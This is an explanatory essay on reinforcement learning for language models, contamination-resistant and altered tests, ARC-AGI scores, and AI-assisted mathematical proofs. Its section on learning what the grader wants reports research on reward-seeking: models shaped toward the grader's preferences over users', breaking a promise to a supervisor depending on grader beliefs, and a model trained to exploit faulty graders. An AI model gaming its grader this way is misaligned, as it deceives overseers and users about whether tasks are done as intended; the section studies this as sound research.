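Most of the fine-tuning described so far trains a model to imitate example answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. It can greatly improve a model's scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new skills or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably.

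### Learning from scored attempts

A typical training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
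4. The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempts then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The step is

new weights = old weights + η × average of (advantage × gradient of the attempt's log probability)

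When an attempt has a positive advantage, the update trains the model on it as on any other text, except that the model wrote this one. The checker only has to identify correct answers, so nobody needs to supply worked solutions. A successful attempt may contain useless steps, and the update makes those more likely too. Over many attempts, the probability of useful steps increases more because they occur more often in successes.

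If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in a formula borrowed from population genetics:

growth of a behaviour per batch = constant × share of attempts that contain it × their average advantage

Growth here means the increase in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight. A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of attempts will at first grow ten times as fast as an equally useful one that appears in 1 per cent, and one that never appears cannot grow. Frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviours would change during training better than frequency alone.

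### Imitation and reward under altered rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a Llama model with 11 billion weights. The model played a card game in which it had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With the cards 2, 3, 3 and queen, for example, 3 × queen − 2 × 3 makes 24 under the old rule but 30 under the new one, so the model needs a different expression, such as 2 × queen × 3 ÷ 3.

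The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The researchers also changed what the model saw, by switching from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both kinds of training started from the same checkpoint:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
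|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Street images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Imitation made the model worse on every test. The score of 1.3 per cent probably does not mean the model could no longer navigate, because a model that kept answering with compass directions would also score close to zero. The gains from reinforcement learning were large for new images but only three or four percentage points for new card values. They also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. In a separate comparison on the text version of the card game, the gain under the new rule was 5.99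 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 with one.

Every training game used the same card values, so neither method required the model to use the rule in the prompt. The difference may come from how far each method moved the weights. The model already assigns fairly high probability to its own attempts, so the prediction gap that Ren described is usually smaller for them than for solutions from other sources.

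In these experiments, reinforcement learning failed completely without some imitation training first, because the original model's rambling replies could not be scored. It also could not stop a checkpoint from applying the training rule if imitation training had gone on too long.

Imitation can also work much better than it did here. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning can match or outperform models trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the remaining gap, so the choice of examples may explain part of the difference between the methods.

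### Counting success over many attempts

A model that solves a problem after training may already have been able to solve it occasionally. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no right answer.

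If 2 of 100 attempts are right, pass@1 is 2 per cent. A random 50 of those attempts will include neither right answer with probability 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25 per cent, so pass@50 is about 75 per cent. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ gives only 64 per cent, and its estimates are too low on average.

Suppose a model initially gets 2 of 100 attempts right on each of two problems. After training, it gets 60 right on the first and none on the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2 to 30 per cent, but its average pass@50 has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. The model is far more reliable on average, but it now solves only one of the two problems.

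In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

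Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The result also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The original model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

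One study concludes that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Imitation did add new solutions in this study, since a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every number of attempts.

A separate finding also suggests that reinforcement learning makes a fairly simple change to a model's weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced the change in each table of weights to its single strongest pattern, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, this pattern can be described with about 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. These patterns alone recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in performance. But a simple change could still connect existing abilities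 in a new way.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

Pass@k results depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they limited k to practical values.

Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. By the pass@k measure, it has become more reliable at something it could already do. But if the solution needs 30 steps, the same improvement takes the model from about one success in a billion attempts to one in five. No researcher would have seen the original model succeed, so the trained model would appear to have a new ability.

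Training directly on the 30-step problems would not work because every attempt would fail, so the model would first have to improve on shorter ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, an ordered series of training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of the original model.

Longer training may help too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning produced strategies that the original model did not find even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 3,000 steps in five subject areas. Its pass@1 and pass@k kept improving, and its answers shared fewer phrases with its pre-training data. One of the programming models that Yue and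 colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, and they left open whether more training would change their result.

In these studies, a solution that looks new could still have been in the pre-training text. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by using a small artificial setting. A transformer first learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and the researchers could inspect every step it wrote. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve held-out problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model only on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the improvement then stopped. These results are the clearest evidence that reward can do more than bring out solutions the model already produces at a reasonable rate, although the new strategies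 still consisted of familiar steps.

### Learning to combine skills

Combining known skills is the new ability that researchers have studied most. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used functions that transform strings of letters. The model could already predict what each of two functions does to a string, and through reinforcement learning it learned to predict the result of applying one after the other. For instance, if *g* reverses a string and *f* doubles it, the model has to work out that "ab" becomes "ba" and then "baba".

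*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict this. It trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often reached more than 69 per cent accuracy on each skill, but usually failed on problems that combined two of them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

Differences in the training problems explain much of the difference in results. *OMEGA* deliberately left out every example that combined the two skills, so the models got no reward for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

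*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with four billion weights solved 69 per cent of chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the chained format, but the models also improved on ordinary tests.

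The models can also recombine steps in arrangements that did not occur in training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with unfamiliar arrangements of brackets. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

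*Select and Improve* (2026) notes that its findings conflict with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped a great deal if the model had earlier imitated some two-problem examples, but not at all if it had only learned to solve the problems separately. A possible reason is that a model with no experience of chains almost never solves one with three problems, so it gets no reward to learn from, whereas it is more likely to solve a chain of two by chance.

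The studies support a narrower claim than either side first made. Reinforcement learning can build solutions that the original model would almost never produce, if the model already has the component skills and sometimes succeeds at a simpler version of the task. There is little evidence that it can teach a missing skill. With a reliable checker, combining existing skills may still be enough to find something new, as in the proofs of open problems.

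### Learning what the grader wants

Each reinforcement learning update strengthens whatever successful attempts have in common, intended or not. That includes attention to the grader, the program or model that scores the attempts. A model that has learned to get high scores behaves the same as one that has learned to do the task as intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and papers in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

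grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users do not − how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader does not

A model that ignores both would have a gap of zero. If a model used the style 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

The gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones, including when the other party was OpenAI's leadership instead of users. It stayed small in comparisons that did not involve the grader. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at late checkpoints than at early ones.

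To check the method, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to exploit faulty graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same kind of test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model.

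The growth formula shows why this could happen. Suppose that a trick useful for only one kind of task appears in 10 per cent of attempts at that task, and that reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1 per cent of attempts at every task. If they are equally useful and there is only one kind of task, the trick grows 100 times as fast. With 100 kinds of task and the same total training, each kind gets a hundredth of the updates, so a trick for one kind starts out growing at the same rate as reasoning about the grader. With 1,000 kinds, reasoning about the grader starts out growing ten times as fast as the trick.

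Checking an answer and splitting a problem into parts also help with many tasks, so the same calculation applies to them. Varied training can therefore strengthen both sound general methods and reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the user wants, good results on new tasks could come from either.

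## Fresh and altered test questions

Developers usually measure a model's abilities with public sets of test questions. Copies of these questions, often with the answers, spread across the web and can end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. A model may then score well partly because it has memorised the answers. Developers try to delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this can miss paraphrases and translations.

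Outside researchers can rarely inspect the training data, so they change the test instead. They write new questions of the same kind, change the details of old questions, or keep a familiar task and alter its rules.

### New questions of the same kind

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Its 1,319 test questions need only the four basic operations. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions in the same style. The two sets were hard to tell apart. People shown four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People also solved about the same number of questions from each set in 15 minutes.

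The worst-affected models did 8 per cent worse on the new questions. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But even these models could solve new problems. Microsoft's small model Phi-2, for example, did 6 per cent worse on the new questions but still solved more than half of them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

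A small drop does not prove that a model's training data were clean. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and solves any other question with probability s. Then

old score = m + (1 − m)s

new score = s

drop = m(1 − s)

If a model has memorised a fifth of the old questions, its score drops by 10 percentage points on fresh questions when it can solve 50 per cent of questions without memorisation, but by only 1 point when it can solve 95 per cent. A strong model can therefore have memorised many test questions without a visible effect on its score, because it would have solved most of them anyway.

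A small drop in score doesn't show how the model solves the new questions either, because a shortcut like the one for addition also works on most new cases.

### Old questions with new details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. These are the accuracies of four of the 25 models they tested:

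| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

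The remarks are misleading cues because every number matters in most school problems, so using all of them usually works. The failures show that the models relied at least partly on this shortcut. The models may still have had a general method, since GPT-4o's score barely changed with new names and numbers, which is hard to explain by memorised answers.

The evidence from new names and numbers is also weaker than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote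 a short program to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns.

A non-significant result does not rule out a drop. There were only 100 original questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent could easily score from 78 to 92 per cent on a random set of that size.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), Długosz and colleagues applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording, but did badly on questions with impossible premises, which they should have declined to answer. The study did not include any recent models.

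Changing the names and numbers in a question has also become a less useful test because developers can now train on questions varied in this way. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) takes problems for its reinforcement learning experiments from a program that fills in GSM-Symbolic templates. When a model has trained on thousands of versions of a template, a new version still comes from its training distribution.

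### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing a rule makes the usual answer wrong. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on 11 tasks with altered rules, which they call counterfactual tasks. GPT-4 gave these results when asked to reason step by step:

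| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

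On the chess task, guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases, so misunderstood instructions cannot explain most of the drop in addition. It added more accurately in base 16 (74.0 per cent) than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. Base 16 is common in computing, so familiarity probably mattered more than similarity.

However, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included 16 worked examples. The low score without examples therefore reflected its default method, not the best it could do. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model.

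*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar test that generates new questions each time. It has nine altered rules for arithmetic, such as using "+" to mean multiplication, reversing the digits of every number or making the result negative. The prompt either states the rule or gives only examples from which the model has to infer it. A model that ignores the rule still scores about 20 per cent, because that share of the questions has the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic.

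GPT-5 scored 83.7 per cent when told the rule without examples. When it had to infer the rule, it scored 73.7 per cent with eight examples and 87.7 per cent with 512. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 81.7 per cent when told the rule but only 51.3 per cent when inferring it from 512 examples. Some answers that the researchers marked wrong were reasonable, because a few examples can fit several rules. With 16 examples, this ambiguity had almost disappeared.

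A control experiment helps to explain the failures. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored about 29 per cent when the usual signs swapped meanings, compared with 96.4 per cent when letters replaced the signs, as in "5 A 4". The model could infer the meaning of an unfamiliar symbol, but it had trouble applying a new meaning to a familiar one such as "+".

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether models can learn the general skill of inferring such rules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth. Compared with the standard instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy fell by 25.5 percentage points when the unseen rule swapped two digits and rose by 0.4 points when it took a remainder. Accuracy rose substantially only when the unseen rule made the result negative, by 31.3 points. Training on eight rules therefore gave the model little general ability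 to infer a ninth, unless that rule was very simple. The experiment used a single small model trained on example answers, so larger models or reinforcement learning might produce better transfer.

### The dispute over larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made four puzzles larger without changing their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

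Models that write long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles above a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

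Lawsen (2025) replies in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the experiment. One objection is decisive for the items it concerns, which are versions of the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models could not have solved those versions.

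Lawsen also points out that the models had to list every move, at about ten tokens each. The limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models were deliberately cutting long answers short, as some of them did explicitly in their outputs.

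Occasional errors on single moves could also make accuracy collapse as solutions get longer, even if the model's method does not change. A model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time would complete 31 moves in 86 per cent of attempts, 255 moves in 28 per cent and 1,023 moves in less than 1 per cent.

When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state a method that works for any number of disks, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

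None of these objections explains a result with smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It typically made a mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. This difference is better evidence that the model relies on familiar material than its collapse on long puzzles is.

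### Whether one test predicts another

Researchers often use a single altered test to judge how well a model generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked whether success on one out-of-distribution test correlates with success on others. They fine-tuned models from two families, with up to 32 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task.

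Better models tend to do better on everything, which would make all the tests appear to agree. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each checkpoint's accuracy on a new dataset from its accuracy on ordinary test questions. If a checkpoint was predicted to score 70 per cent and scored 75, it had a surplus of 5 points. The researchers then measured whether checkpoints with a surplus on one dataset tended to have one on another.

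The study found no consistent pattern. Performance on two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The 30-billion-weight version of OPT averaged 86.0 per cent on one new dataset and 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The study covers only one task and models fine-tuned on at most 128 examples, but its results are a reason not to treat generalisation as a single quantity that one test can measure.

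### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles designed to be new to every test-taker. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The organisation that runs the tests keeps some puzzles unpublished and reports top scores only on those, according to its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on that version in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

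ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Scores on the unpublished games rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
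| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup determines what a model can remember between moves. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The same model scored 37 points higher with the adapted setup, so a low score on the standard one can reflect poor memory as well as an inability to work out the game.

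ARC Prize also counted actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error would take far more actions, so the model must have quickly worked out or recognised the mechanics of each game.

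Its notes give some evidence of how it did this. For each game, it made up a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the steps of its plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. The program is more informative than the score, because a program that predicts the next state of a game has to capture at least some of its rules.

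### The effect of training on similar puzzles

Keeping the test games unpublished prevents a model from memorising their solutions, as long as the games do not leak. Developers can still train on the published games or on thousands of similar ones made for the purpose. Such games suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the player has won.

After such training, an unpublished game would be like a withheld sum in the addition example, a new case from a familiar range. The model might have learned strategies that work across these games, such as trying each control once and watching which objects move. It would still be generalising, because it would have to work out the rules of a game it had never seen. But its score would be weaker evidence that it could learn a completely different kind of task as quickly. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot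 tell how much of the rise from under 1 per cent came from practice on similar games.

Practice does not guarantee success on unseen games either. Training on eight altered rules did little to help Qwen2.5 7B with a ninth, and an entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. If GPT-6 Astra did succeed because it trained on similar games, something it learned carried over to games with different rules. Testing how far this ability extends would require tasks unlike any of the games. ARC Prize notes that all of its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack.

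## Solutions to open problems that were in no training document

Even a secret test game may resemble games that a developer made for training. Open problems partly avoid this difficulty, because no training document contains their solutions. A model's solution is stronger evidence of generalisation if the model had to add more to published ideas.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked without relying on human judgement. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step. The result can mislead only if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem, the proof uses an extra assumption or the checker is faulty. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers excluded these errors for one proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, two tools confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement, and several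 independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Such checks matter because AI-written proofs can contain mistakes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results from an unreleased internal model, and only some had Lean versions, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 because of a sign error, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

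### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October results with a Lean version was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle made of points joined by links. Each point gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, we can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the links, and trying another colour if we reach a contradiction.

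The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a colouring has to break a few rules, so that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies 99 per cent of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies even 1 per cent. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of others, and most researchers believe that no such methods exist. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard for many optimisation problems to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation.

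OpenAI's model wrote the proof, but people had posed the question and produced two decades of partial results. Experts were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the AI proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students published a 95-page proof of a weaker, related conjecture.

Proofs in this area typically rely on a code, which spreads a point's colour over many symbols so that a test can detect inconsistent answers by reading only a few of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The code is built recursively and differs from those specialists normally use. Moshkovitz also found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. These were her first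 reactions on the night of the release, when apparently nobody had yet understood the whole proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows hardly faster than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis.

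*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. The timeline starts with another AI result, which OpenAI had announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November.

The argument is based on one that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in other number systems. A polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, even if we count each zero as many times as it repeats, which is called its multiplicity. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point we want to count, there can be at most 100 such points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called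 theta lifts, with a length of about √X for numbers up to X. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

This is one participant's account, and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Still, Alpöge credits the model with specific mathematical ideas as well as the technical work. The first version of the proof had 17 million lines. By 25 November, a group at Anthropic, also using Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000.

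### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that fluid flows can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

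De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the announcement started a heated dispute about how much people and AI had each contributed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a rival proof, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI was criticised for allegedly bullying them. Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* what counts as an AI discovery when it builds on earlier human research.

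If the agents found the method themselves, the proof is evidence that they can choose a promising approach as well as carry it out. If people supplied the method, it is evidence mainly of the second ability. The computer check verifies only that the proof is correct, so it cannot settle who found the method. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, also with heavy AI assistance, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

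### How new the methods are

Experts have had more time to study another of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis says that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power below 1, though not as low as the square root. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that it would. It partly used techniques developed by Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Quanta Magazine also reported that an AI result from May 2026 on distances between points used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved on it within weeks.

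The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may follow the same pattern. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used automated text analysis to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, three of them found by people, by field of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador is not a mathematician, and the sorting was rough. Some of the spread could also come from background material that the proof had to include because Lean's shared library lacked it.

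It is too early to say whether the proof contains a fundamentally new idea. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still reduces the proof to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A new connection between old ideas can still be a major discovery. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a connection between unconnected areas. Williams reports that Tao later suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. According to Zador, Tao said in October that the problem was beyond current AI.

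The proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters for the view that models succeed only close to their training examples, because the hypothesis was the best-known candidate for a problem far from them. The proof does not show that a model could have solved it without Alpöge. But if the problem now counts as close to known results, "close" has to include connections that specialists missed for 160 years.

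De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight and that the AI proofs do not. The quasi-Riemann proof is a counterexample to the second claim, since experts have begun to learn from it. A lack of insight would be a reason to value a proof less, but not evidence that the model had memorised it.

### Deductive and inductive closure
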